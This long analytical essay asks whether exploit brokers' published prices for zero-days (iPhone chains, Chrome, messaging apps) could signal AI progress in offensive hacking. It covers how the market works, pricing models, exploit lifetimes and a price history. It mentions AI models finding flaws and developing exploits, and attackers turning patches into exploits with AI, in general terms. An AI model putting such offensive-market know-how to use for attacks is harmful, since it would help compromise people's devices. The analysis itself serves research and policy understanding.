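# Zero-day exploit broker prices as a leading indicator of AI-enabled hacking

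## What exploit brokers buy and why their prices might reveal AI progress

An exploit broker is a company that buys working attacks on software from the people who write them and resells them, mostly to governments. The attacks and most of the deals are secret, but since 2015 a few brokers have published the maximum prices they will pay for, say, an attack on an iPhone or the Chrome browser. Meanwhile, artificial intelligence has become good at finding flaws in software, which may be making some of the skilled labour behind an attack cheaper. If so, brokers ought to notice before the public does, and their published prices might reflect it. How plausible this is depends on what brokers buy.

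### An attack on a phone, stage by stage

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain control or access. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, March 2026) describes a set of exploits that gave attackers full control of an iPhone after the victim opened a web page. One campaign used a fake Snapchat site, and another used a genuine Ukrainian site that the attackers had altered.

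Getting that far took several stages, because Apple protects the iPhone in layers. The attackers first had to run their own code inside Safari's JavaScript engine, which executes the programs in web pages. Recent iPhones also check that certain memory addresses carry a valid signature, and the attackers needed a separate vulnerability to get around that check. The check is a mitigation, a platform defence that makes whole classes of flaw harder to exploit even when nobody has found the individual flaws. Even after bypassing it, the attackers were still in a sandbox, a walled-off area with little access to the rest of the phone. One exploit took them from there into the process that handles graphics, another into a system service with wider permissions, and the last, against the kernel at the core of the operating system, gave them full control of the phone.

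An exploit chain combines several exploits in this way to get from first contact to full control. DarkSword used six vulnerabilities, but two were alternative ways in for different versions of the iPhone's software, so an attack on any one phone used five.

A zero-day is a vulnerability, or an exploit for one, that the product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Google's analysts found that attackers had used three of the six flaws as zero-days. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched them all by the release of iOS 26.3. That made them n-days, which are flaws already disclosed or patched but still usable against phones that have not been updated. A suspected Russian espionage group was still using the chain in March 2026. N-days have buyers too. Exodus Intelligence, a broker in Texas, was offering money for both zero-days and n-days when Fortune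 (2016) wrote about it.

DarkSword was a one-click attack because the victim only had to open the page. A zero-click attack requires no action from the victim and might arrive through a messaging app, for instance. Brokers price the two separately. *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, by the security company TrendAI, lists the broker Crowdfense's categories as of early 2026. Zero-click chains were at the top, with Crowdfense offering up to $7 million for the iPhone.

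The buyer of such a chain mostly gets a way into the phone. The groups that Google saw using DarkSword finished the attack with different spyware, which copied data such as message databases and location history. The chain's value therefore depends on the whole sequence working, undetected and every time, on the phones the buyer cares about. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes several stages: an input that crashes a program may give an attacker nothing useful, a useful foothold may not lead to a reliable exploit, and an exploit that is reliable in the laboratory may fail against a well-defended target. According to the paper, the high published prices are for "exclusive, working capability", which a list of bugs does not provide, however long it is.

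### Who sells and who buys

The sellers are researchers who work alone or in small teams. Some have also reported flaws to programmes that get them fixed. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, reported dozens of browser flaws to such programmes before he began selling exploits to an Italian spyware company.

Brokers connect these people with customers. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Tech Monitor (2022) that a good developer may have no government contacts, and that a broker provides the introduction and some trust. Three brokers matter most for the price record. The founders of Vupen, an older exploit company, launched Zerodium in 2015, and Wikipedia's *Zerodium* entry lists it as defunct since 2025. Crowdfense operates from the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero is Russian, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in February 2026. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian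 firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026), the Treasury alleged that Operation Zero acquired eight tools that a US company had built for the American government and selected allies, and resold them to at least one unauthorised user.

The final buyers are mainly national governments. Smeets named the intelligence agencies of the United States and Britain, and said that many European countries do not buy at all. Spyware vendors such as Israel's NSO Group also buy zero-days. A good exploit is worth a great deal to these vendors because they build it into a surveillance product that they sell to governments.

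A researcher can also report a flaw for a bug bounty, a reward that the product's maker, or someone acting on its behalf, pays so that the flaw can be fixed. The Zero Day Initiative, which TrendAI runs, buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers. According to its page *How It Works*, its staff validate a submission before deciding on an offer, and the researcher keeps the rights if the two sides do not agree. Bounties are usually far smaller than brokers' offers. In 2016, for example, Exodus advertised more than double Apple's top reward. Bounties also pay for something different, because a broker's customer needs the flaw to stay open.

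### How a sale runs

Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) describes how the American broker buys exploits. The researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, proves their identity and fills in a form describing the exploit. Netragard works out a price with its buyer, which the researcher can accept or decline. The researcher sends the code only after accepting. Netragard tests it, lets the researcher fix any faults, and then sends a contract that transfers all rights. It pays in three equal monthly instalments. Crowdfense described a similar process when it opened its online platform in 2018. Zerodium promised to finish testing within a week and to send the first payment within a week.

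A 2015 leak of the email archive of Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company that bought from Toropov, showed the buyer's side of such deals. In *Hacking Team*, the security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich (2015) reconstructed the company's purchases from the emails, and they look a lot like ordinary software procurement. For its first purchase from Toropov, the company had three days to check that the exploit worked on the advertised targets. When it tested another exploit, for Adobe Reader, the exploit failed on a recent version of Windows. The broker, Netragard, pointed out that the specification had never included that version, and the developer offered to add it for a further $30,000.

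Price also depends on exclusivity, the seller's promise that no one else will get the exploit. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a shared one, though another broker took only a fifth off for a buyer willing to share. The promise is hard to enforce because a researcher who has sold a secret still knows it, and Smeets thinks a buyer can never be sure of being the only one.

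Payment comes in stages because an exploit can suddenly become nearly worthless. The maker may patch the flaw, or someone else may find it independently, which is known in the trade as rediscovery or a collision. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) gave the typical terms as half the price up front, a quarter after 30 days if the flaw is still undiscovered, and the last quarter 30 days later. Toropov's first sales to Hacking Team followed roughly that split. When a maker patched the third exploit within a month of the sale, he supplied another for free as a warranty. Support can also include updates. Google's analysts saw one group's copy of DarkSword gain a module for a newer version of iOS over a few weeks in November 2025.

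### Selling without a reference price

Before brokers published price lists, researchers selling exploits had almost no idea how much to ask for. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency, described two of his own attempts to sell them.

In the summer of 2005 Miller found a remotely exploitable flaw in a common Linux background program, but a dispute with his former employer over whether the finding was classified delayed him until July 2006. A friend whose company had government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies for a 10% cut. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed at once, which made him suspect that he had asked for too little. The deal required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do,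 so Miller gave the buyer the code to try to make it work. Two weeks later the buyer was still trying, and Miller was getting nervous because he had given away the only thing he had to sell. He posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list, inside a made-up message asking after another hacker. The hash was a short fingerprint that could later prove he had the exploit without revealing it. A few days later he settled for $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and the cheque came in September.

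The same flaw drew figures of $10,000, $80,000 and $50,000 within weeks. Miller wrote that he might have been off "by a factor of ten or more".

His second attempt went worse. An acquaintance had found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint in January 2007, and Miller guessed it might sell for $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers were as low as $5,000. He had settled on $12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

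Miller also collected the price estimates he could find from officials, brokers and journalists' reports. Based on these, he reckoned that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. Sellers could not easily narrow that range by approaching several buyers. Describing a flaw in enough detail to get a serious offer could let the buyer find it independently, and someone might patch it while the seller was still making calls.

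A public price list filled that gap. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits* covered the first well-known one in November 2015 and described it as an attempt to attract researchers who were then working for bug bounties. The list let those researchers compare Zerodium's prices with bounties, and it gave everyone else, for the first time, prices to track from year to year.

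### The hypothesis

Exploit brokers' posted prices, the maximums on their public lists, could reveal progress in AI. If AI cuts the labour needed to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, researchers would offer more exploits. Brokers would have more sellers to choose from, so they would pay less and lower their posted prices. They would do this before the public sees the attacks that the extra exploits make possible.

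If all of that held, posted prices would be a leading indicator, meaning they would change before outsiders could see a rise in attacks. Building permits are the usual example, since builders apply for them well before the construction appears in economic statistics. Google counts the zero-days that attackers have used, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reported that Google's average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. An attack enters that count only after someone detects it, which can take months. Google's analysts first saw the DarkSword exploit chain in use in early November 2025, suspected from the code that its developers had written part of it months before, and published their findings in March 2026. The chain existed, and presumably changed hands, for perhaps half a year with no public sign of it. A price change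 during those months would have been a useful early signal.

At least one company has used exploit prices to draw a conclusion about AI, though the prices came from criminal forums rather than brokers. *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти*, an August 2026 article on the Russian news site CNews, reported that the security company Bi.Zone had found exploit prices on such forums holding level. Bi.Zone took this as evidence of steady demand, which it attributed to known AI tools not yet being able to write a finished, working exploit, so that attackers still had to buy from specialists. It would be an overstatement to call this reasoning a measurement of AI progress.

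Prices would also have stayed level if supply and demand had grown together. Bi.Zone itself saw sellers leaving the forums for private channels, where outsiders cannot follow prices. Pesoli and colleagues note that Anthropic had by then also shown its Mythos Preview model developing exploits on its own, though access to the model was restricted.

For brokers' posted prices to do better, four things have to be true.

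Broker prices can reveal AI progress only if they respond to supply. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the cost of producing an exploit limits how many people can offer one, but that the price also depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, exclusivity, legal risk and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to the same target. They accept that prices can fall when there are too many exploits of one kind. But the relevant supply is that of finished exploits. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from 5,045 a month in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of those disclosed during the year. Such a surge in disclosures could leave the price of an iPhone exploit chain unchanged.

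Posted prices are a useful indicator only if they track what brokers actually pay. Brokers don't have to update their web pages when they start paying less. TrendAI's survey of price lists in early 2026 still relied on Crowdfense's 2024 programme.

Using prices as an indicator also requires separating AI's effect from everything else that moves them. Apple and Google keep adding mitigations, governments change what they want, and brokers run into their own problems. Zerodium's closure and the sanctions on Operation Zero both changed the public record within about a year, and both can be explained without AI.

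Finally, prices have to move early, and whether they do may depend on which attacks AI helps with first. Google's researchers think most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from n-days, and that attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into exploits. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw for the defenders, and a group was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure. Attackers who work this way don't need a broker, so their attacks could multiply without any zero-day sales.

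## How an exploit's price is set, and why AI could lower or raise it

In the early 2000s, before brokers published price lists, computer scientists developed the idea that a price can show how hard software is to attack. They meant it for software makers that wanted to prove their products were secure, but the conditions they attached to it matter for brokers' prices too.

### Price as a measure of security

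Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed that customers compare the security of rival products by their cost to break, the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding a vulnerability in a product and exploiting it. Cryptographers already rated ciphers by what an adversary would have to spend on the best equipment and methods. The company RSA had offered rewards of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys its system used. As long as nobody claimed a reward, customers had some reason to think that breaking the keys cost more than the reward.

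For ordinary software, a company could find an upper limit on the cost of breaking a rival's product by buying one exploit for it. If a researcher sells for $10,000, a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price, so the product costs at most $10,000 to break. To find a lower limit for its own product, the company would offer a reward for every new vulnerability and fix each one until the reports stopped. Anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would presumably have done so by then. Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A researcher who held out for more would risk losing the money to someone who reported the same flaw first.

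*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a rising reward as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. Standard auction theory assumes that the sellers are neutral about risk, that each values a flaw independently of the others, and that their valuations come from the same distribution. Ozment thought the last assumption would fail, because testers in different countries would value the same reward differently. Testers also have to learn the product first, which might put many of them off. Some might collude to hold out for more, or report a flaw and then sell it to attackers before the patch arrived. Even if none of this happened, an unclaimed reward would only approximate the cost to break, because it also has to cover the sellers' risk and the trouble of selling.

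A broker's price list looks like Schechter's scheme, but brokers seldom disclose the most informative part, which is whether anyone accepted the offer. Crowdfense's offer of up to $7 million for an iPhone chain could mean that nobody can make one for less, or that Crowdfense bought three last year. Brokers also don't get flaws repaired, so a sale leaves the product as easy to break as before.

### The seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling

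A sale can only happen at a price between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay.

The seller's minimum price depends partly on the cost of the work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used the records of a private group that wrote exploits between 2002 and 2016. The developers interviewed usually needed about a month to find a usable flaw, and the group's records showed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. At a salary of $150,000 a year plus 40% in overheads, the labour came to about $30,000. Governments were then paying $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits. Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of an exploit's price comes from its inherent value and the lack of supply, and relatively little from labour.

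Their estimate could be much too low because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out failed searches. About $17,000 of the $30,000 pays for the search and $13,000 for writing the exploit. If four searches failed for every one that succeeded, the labour behind each finished exploit would cost about $99,000, which is the top of the usual price range. The estimate also describes fairly ordinary exploits from a decade ago, and a chain of five exploits for a current iPhone would cost far more.

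The cost of developing an exploit mainly affects whether a researcher starts the work. Once the exploit exists, that money is spent, and the lowest price the seller will accept depends on who else would buy it. One alternative is a bug bounty, and some bounties have become less generous. SecurityWeek reported that when Google lowered its Chrome bounties in 2026, it noted that AI and automation were helping its own teams fix risks faster than ever. Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, wrote in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that Apple had paused its bounty programme altogether. With weaker alternatives, sellers might accept less from brokers.

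Bounties can't rise without limit either. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market that the bounty company built with MIT and Harvard researchers around 2015. It argues that very high bounties would tempt developers to quit their jobs and hunt for bugs, leaving nobody to fix them. Above the highest workable bounty, the only buyers left are those who want to use the flaw.

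The most a buyer will pay for an exploit depends on what the access is worth and on the cheapest other way to get it. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?*, a blog post about bounties, compares exploits with human spying, which is dangerous, expensive and hard to keep secret. Next to that, a million dollars for a way into a phone can look cheap. But Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, says buyers want a result and don't much care how they get it (Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*). Cheaper methods, such as a stolen password, a known flaw on an unpatched phone or a tap on the telephone network, may do just as well.

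The two limits can be far apart, and competition decides where the price falls between them. Suppose a government values an iPhone chain at $5 million and the researcher who wrote it could otherwise get $500,000. If a second researcher has an equivalent chain and the government needs only one, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $500,000. If there is only one chain, but a second government values it at $4 million and both want it exclusively, the price will be between $4 million and $5 million. The price differs by millions of dollars between the two cases, even though the phone is equally secure and the chain cost the same to write.

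Brokers can sell one exploit several times. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) presents a formal model of such a market. Any number of attackers can use the same exploit at once, but if the product's maker buys it, the maker fixes the flaw and the exploit becomes worthless to everyone else. Attackers in the model therefore pay to delay the maker finding out. A broker who finds several such buyers can pay the researcher more than any one of them would.

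Guo and colleagues also include the problem that made Charlie Miller nervous, that buyers who see an exploit's details before paying can take them without paying. But a buyer who hasn't seen the details can't tell whether the exploit is new or one it already owns. The risk of buying a duplicate was modest when two people rarely found the same flaw. If AI makes duplicates common, buyers have a reason to offer less for exploits they haven't inspected.

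Pesoli and colleagues put most of these considerations into one expression:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

P is the price, U is how useful the exploit is to the buyer, S is scarcity, X is exclusivity along with operational constraints, R is legal and disclosure risk, and A is the available substitutes. Pesoli and colleagues don't specify the function f, so the expression can't be used to calculate a price. It is mostly useful as a reminder that production cost affects price only through scarcity. An AI system that halved the cost of producing exploits would not necessarily halve their price, and might not change it at all if the same few people were still the only sellers. For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues decline to infer market prices from the bug-finding costs that AI companies report.

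### What an exploit is worth while it lasts

In Guo and colleagues' model, a buyer's value builds up over the time the exploit stays alive. With a few simplifying assumptions, that gives a formula for the buyer's maximum:

value = v / (r + h)

Here v is what a year of access is worth to the buyer, r is the discount rate, which makes money next year count for less than money now, and h is the exploit's death rate. If h is 15% a year, a buyer who keeps 100 exploits and replaces each one as it dies will replace about 15 a year. The chance that an exploit is still alive after t years is e^(−ht), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up v × e^(−(r+h)t) over all future time gives the exploit's value to the buyer, v / (r + h). This is the formula financial analysts use for a permanent income, v / r, with the death rate added to the discount rate.

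Suppose a government gets $1 million a year from access to a certain phone and uses a discount rate of 5%. At a death rate of 15%, the exploit is worth $1 million / (0.05 + 0.15), or $5 million. If the death rate rises to 95%, the exploit is worth only $1 million. The most this buyer would pay has fallen by 80%, although the phone is no easier to attack and researchers' costs are the same.

The buyer's yearly spending rises even though the price falls. Keeping one exploit working at all times costs h times the price each year. If the buyer pays the full value, that is 0.15 × $5 million = $0.75 million a year before the change and 0.95 × $1 million = $0.95 million after it. Spending grows by about a quarter because the buyer makes more than six times as many purchases, each at a price 80% lower. Someone watching a price list would see only the lower price, although researchers' total income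 from this buyer would have grown. The yearly bill can never exceed v, which is $1 million here, however high the death rate goes.

The formula also implies that trade stops when a chain is worth less to the buyer than it costs to produce. If a chain costs $2 million to produce, the buyer and seller have $3 million to divide at the lower death rate. At the higher rate no price suits them both, and researchers will stop making that chain unless their costs fall or access becomes more valuable. For the chain to be worth $5 million again at a death rate of 95%, a year of access would have to be worth $5 million.

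Real exploits fit the formula only roughly. An agency that wants one person's message history gets nearly everything in the first week, so it hardly cares whether the exploit lasts one year or seven, but a spyware vendor that has promised customers continuous access cares a great deal. Exploits also need maintenance, because each update to the product can break them. Ellis considers this the most underrated cost in the business, and gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs another $200,000 a month in maintenance. This cost is subtracted from v. If maintenance cost the government in the earlier example $400,000 a year, the exploit would be worth $3 million instead of $5 million at the lower death rate. AI that made updating an exploit cheaper would therefore raise what buyers could pay for it.

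### How long exploits have lasted

The lower death rate in the example comes from the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart tracked 127 exploits from the day the group found the underlying flaw until an outsider made it public, if one ever did. They used methods from medical research that allow for subjects still alive when a study ends. The death rate was 14.5% a year (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 18.6%), which gives an average life of 6.9 years. None of the features they tested, such as the platform or the type of flaw, was a statistically significant predictor of how long an exploit lived.

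Of the 127 exploits, 26 (about a fifth) died in their first year, and a quarter were dead within 18 months. At a constant death rate of 14.5% a year, that would have taken nearly two years. Another quarter were likely to survive for more than nine and a half years.

Those figures describe exploits that the group made itself. It also bought nine from outside researchers, and seven of them died, at an average age of 1.4 years. Ablon and Bogart left those seven out of the main analysis because nobody had recorded when the original researchers found the flaws. The sample is tiny, but it may be more relevant to brokers' prices. It implies an annual death rate of around 70%, which would make the exploit in the example worth about $1.3 million.

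In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of the broker Exodus Intelligence said in 2017 that the average shelf life he had seen was about one year, with a range of one month to three years. That average means a death rate of about 100% a year, slightly worse than the bad case in the example. For part of the market, then, short lives were normal before AI was good at finding flaws.

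| Death rate (h) | Average life | Where the figure comes from | Value at v = $1M, r = 5% | Yearly spending on replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 years | Close to RAND's main estimate | $5.0M | $0.75M |
| 70% | 1.4 years | The dead exploits that RAND's group had bought | $1.3M | $0.93M |
| 95% | About 1 year | Close to Brown's estimate | $1.0M | $0.95M |
| 400% | 3 months | Hypothetical | $0.25M | $0.99M |

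AI would affect lifetimes most directly through rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The yearly figure is lower than the death rate partly because the stockpile included exploits for products whose makers no longer updated them, and others whose status was unclear.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher rediscovery rate than RAND, based on public records of flaws in software such as Chrome and Android. More than one party had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, and the rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Brokers' exploits are probably harder to find than the average reported bug, so the RAND figure may be more accurate for expensive exploits.

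Neither study could see flaws that two parties had found and both kept secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to the RAND figure in The Intercept (2017). It matters because critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival states holding the same exploits. A secret duplicate affects the price differently from a patch because the exploit still works, so the buyer at first loses only exclusivity. But the other owner may use it carelessly and get it caught, which raises the death rate for both. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Max Smeets argues that not knowing who else has an exploit encourages governments to use it quickly, before they lose it. That would shorten its life further.

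### Half-days

Ablon and Bogart suggested that rediscovery might have been rare because exploit writers and bug reporters looked for different flaws with different methods. Automated testing tends to find flaws near the surface of a program, while people who wrote exploits for governments often read the code by hand and looked deeper.

Widely available AI models weaken that explanation, because the two groups may now be asking the same model similar questions. In April 2026, developers on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall discussed whether there was any point in keeping AI-discovered flaws secret until a patch was ready. One advised treating them as already public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, added that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). Ondrej Vlcek, of the security company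 AISLE, thinks that a flaw found with a single generic prompt stays exclusive for practically no time (Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*).

In August 2026 d'Antoine called the resulting kind of exploit a "half-day". It targets a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, in a product that AI models are examining so heavily that the buyer has to assume the exploit will not last long. It is as valuable as any other zero-day, but for less time, so in the formula v stays the same and h goes up. If half-days last three months on average, the exploit in the example is worth about $250,000, and the buyer needs four a year. D'Antoine expects buyers to end up with duplicates of exploits they already own, or to discover that a rival has bought the same one. She also thinks this market could swing quickly between glut and shortage. Her company works in this industry and her article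 has no sales data, so the half-day is best taken as an informed insider's description of where the market is heading.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale before AI. After researchers learned that attackers had exploited the way Windows handles fonts, so many people went looking for font flaws that they eliminated nearly all of them. Some told Ablon and Bogart that any remaining flaws were not worth exploiting, because with so many people searching they wouldn't stay secret for long.

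The group in the RAND data also held 24 exploits for flaws very close in the code to ones that had become public. By 2016, patches had disabled 13 of them (54%), while outsiders had found about 36% of the whole collection. The sample is again small, but attention to a piece of code seems to have made the other flaws in it more likely to be patched.

### How AI could move the price

**Cheaper discovery** should lower prices, especially when finding the flaw is a large part of the work. In RAND's estimate, a tool that found flaws for free would save $17,000 of an exploit's $30,000 cost, and the researcher would still have to write the exploit. If several sellers of similar exploits had the tool, competition would force them to pass on the saving, but the only seller of an iPhone chain could keep it. Pesoli and colleagues point out that fuzzing, which feeds programs malformed inputs until they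 crash, had already made some types of flaw much cheaper to find, yet high-end exploits stayed expensive. AI could cut costs more than fuzzing did because the best models also write exploits.

**More sellers** should lower prices more reliably, since competition can push the price down to the seller's next-best offer. The skill to write exploits has been very concentrated. Three of the 21 researchers whose careers Ablon and Bogart charted accounted for 92 of about 200 exploits. A May 2026 commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that AI reduces the talent needed at every stage and lets new spyware companies into the market. Ellis disagrees about the hardest targets, where he expects experts using AI to pull further ahead of everyone else. If he is right, the same few sellers of iPhone exploit chains would each produce more, but they would have less reason to undercut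 each other than many newcomers would. His evidence includes a 2025 contest in which experienced security teams took the top three places with AI systems they had built. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much expert help they need now.

**Faster rediscovery** lowers the value of each exploit by raising its death rate. It also reduces what sellers can expect to collect under the usual staged payments, with half the price paid up front and the rest over 60 days. A seller can expect to collect 99% of the headline price at a death rate of 15%, about 95% at a death rate of 95%, and 81% for an exploit with an average life of three months. The seller's expected income would fall even if the broker kept its listed prices the same. Brokers could cut it further by holding back more of the money for longer, or by requiring a free replacement.

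If buyers made their own exploits, the most they would pay a broker would fall. A government that can make its own exploit chain for $1.5 million won't pay a broker $5 million. Many governments can already choose between making and buying. Of the 14 iPhone exploits in a leak of CIA documents, the agency had bought only four, according to Smeets. The Atlantic Council's commentary suggests that cheaper tools might reduce demand for commercial spyware as more states develop their own. Ablon and Bogart found that bought exploits didn't last nearly as long as those made in-house, which gives governments another reason to make their own. Brokers would then sell fewer exploits at lower prices, even if governments were using more exploits than ever.

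**Defenders removing easy flaws** pushes the price both up and down. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and one Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11 in the equivalent update the year before, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Some of these fixes must have made exploits that governments were holding useless, and the risk of more fixes lowers what a buyer will pay for the next exploit. HackerOne's model predicted such an effect, finding that better tools for defenders would drain the attackers' stockpile more efficiently than more people would, because the tools would make both sides find the same flaws more often.

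Patching also makes new exploits harder to write if it removes the flaws that are easy to find, which would push up the price of the exploits that remain. The effect depends on how many usable flaws a product contains, and nobody knows that number for any major product. Removing 400 flaws from a mature product makes little difference if it contains thousands, but if it contains 500, the next search will take much longer.

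**Buyers replacing dead exploits** could push prices up even though each exploit is worth less. Suppose researchers supply plenty of browser exploits, and competition among them holds the price at $800,000 when buyers would pay up to $5 million. Then the annual death rate rises from 15% to 95%. The most a buyer will pay falls to $1 million, but each buyer now needs an exploit about once a year instead of once every seven years. If researchers can't produce six times as many, buyers will bid against each other, and the price could climb almost to $1 million, a rise of nearly a quarter despite the 80% fall in an exploit's value.

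Several of these effects will probably occur together, in proportions that vary by product. Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to divide. Raw bug reports would get cheaper, well-documented reports that help a maker fix a flaw would gain value, and finished exploit chains would still be sold and priced separately. On a single broker's list, the price of an exploit for ordinary office software might then fall while the price of an iPhone chain rose.

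### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what each effect would do if nothing else changed. It is based on the reasoning above, not on sales data. Prices fall in several rows for different reasons. A price cut could mean that many new sellers are entering the market or that governments have stopped buying, and these would have opposite implications for how many attacks to expect. The number of sales would usually show which explanation is right, and contract terms would help, but brokers rarely publish either.

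| What AI changes | Price per exploit | Number sold | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery gets cheaper for existing sellers | Falls if they compete, otherwise hardly moves | Rises | Little change |
| More people can write exploits | Falls towards the seller's next-best offer | Rises | Exclusivity and support cost little extra, and brokers test more strictly |
| Others find the same flaws sooner | Falls | Rises if buyers replace what they lose | Less money up front, longer waits for the rest, free replacements, a smaller premium for exclusivity |
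| Buyers make their own | Falls | Falls | Buyers hire researchers or buy single parts of a chain |
| Defenders remove easy flaws | Falls for exploits likely to die soon, rises for those that are hard to find | Falls | Buyers pay for long searches in advance |
| Buyers need replacements faster than researchers can supply them | Rises, up to a lower ceiling | Rises | Subscriptions and standing orders |

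## What brokers have offered since 2012

The public record of exploit prices begins in March 2012, when Forbes printed a chart by the journalist Andy Greenberg of the going rates for exploits in common products. iPhone exploits had the highest prices, at $100,000 to $250,000, and Adobe Reader exploits had the lowest, at $5,000 to $30,000. These prices assume that the sale is exclusive, the exploit works on the newest version of the product, and the maker doesn't know about the flaw. The whole chart is in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of figures from news reports, leaks and court records.

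Greenberg estimated what exploits sold for, whereas the lists that brokers have published since 2015 show the most they will pay. Part of any rise after 2012 may come from comparing estimated sale prices with maximum offers. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022), which includes four of the Forbes ranges, warns that they may not reflect the true market, since many high-value sales probably happen in more secretive places.

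### The price lists

Zerodium's first list, in November 2015, offered up to $500,000 for a remote takeover of an iPhone, $100,000 for an Android phone and $80,000 for a browser such as Chrome or Safari. In September 2016 the company tripled its iPhone price to $1.5 million. In August 2017 it added messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal at $500,000 and raised its Chrome price to $150,000. According to Wccftech, Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said customers badly wanted to get into these apps and that the apps gave researchers few places to look for flaws.

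Zerodium revised the list twice in 2019. In January it raised its top iPhone price to $2 million and its price for messaging apps to $1 million, according to Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*. SecurityWeek reported that it also doubled its offers to $1 million for zero-click attacks on Windows and to $500,000 for exploits of Chrome and the web servers Apache and IIS. In September it offered $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain with persistence, meaning the attacker keeps access after the phone restarts. A year earlier, its top price for an Android exploit was $200,000, according to MacSurfer's *Android exploits are now worth more than iOS exploits*.

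Crowdfense began buying publicly in April 2018, with an announced budget of $10 million (Crowdfense, 2018) and a top price of $3 million, according to BGR. In 2019 it raised the budget to $15 million (Crowdfense, 2019) but kept the same top price, which applied to zero-click chains for both iPhone and Android, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. In 2024 its top offers rose to $7 million for the iPhone, $5 million for Android and $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

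The Russian broker Operation Zero offered at most $200,000 until early 2023. In September 2023 it offered $20 million for a full chain against an iPhone or Android phone, and in March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for one against the messaging app Telegram. In August 2025 its founder cut the phone price to $2.5 million. That same month, a start-up called Advanced Security Solutions offered $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

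In 2026 the Virginia company IRIS C2 advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million for exploits on all major platforms. Krebs on Security (2026) found that its public face was Jacob Wohl, who pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022 and has a history of creating fake intelligence companies. Wohl mentioned federal contracts but would not give details. His top price equals Crowdfense's iPhone price, and he could have copied it, so the offer is weak evidence of what anyone was paying in 2026.

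The table gives the highest published price in each category, in US dollars. A dash means there is no comparable figure for that date.

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android | Chrome | Safari | Messaging apps | Windows | Web servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2012 | None (Forbes estimates) | $100K–$250K | $30K–$60K | $80K–$200K | $60K–$150K | – | $60K–$120K | – |
| Nov 2015 | Zerodium | $500K | $100K | $80K | $80K | – | – | – |
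| Sep 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5M | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aug 2017 | Zerodium | $1.5M | – | $150K | – | $500K | – | – |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | – | $500K | – | $1M | $1M | $500K |
| Mar 2019 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M | $1.5M (desktop) | $2.5M (iPhone) | $1.5M | – | – |
| Sep 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | $2.5M | $500K | – | $1.5M | $1M | $500K |
| May 2020 | Zerodium | $2M | $2.5M | – | $0 (buying paused) | – | – | – |
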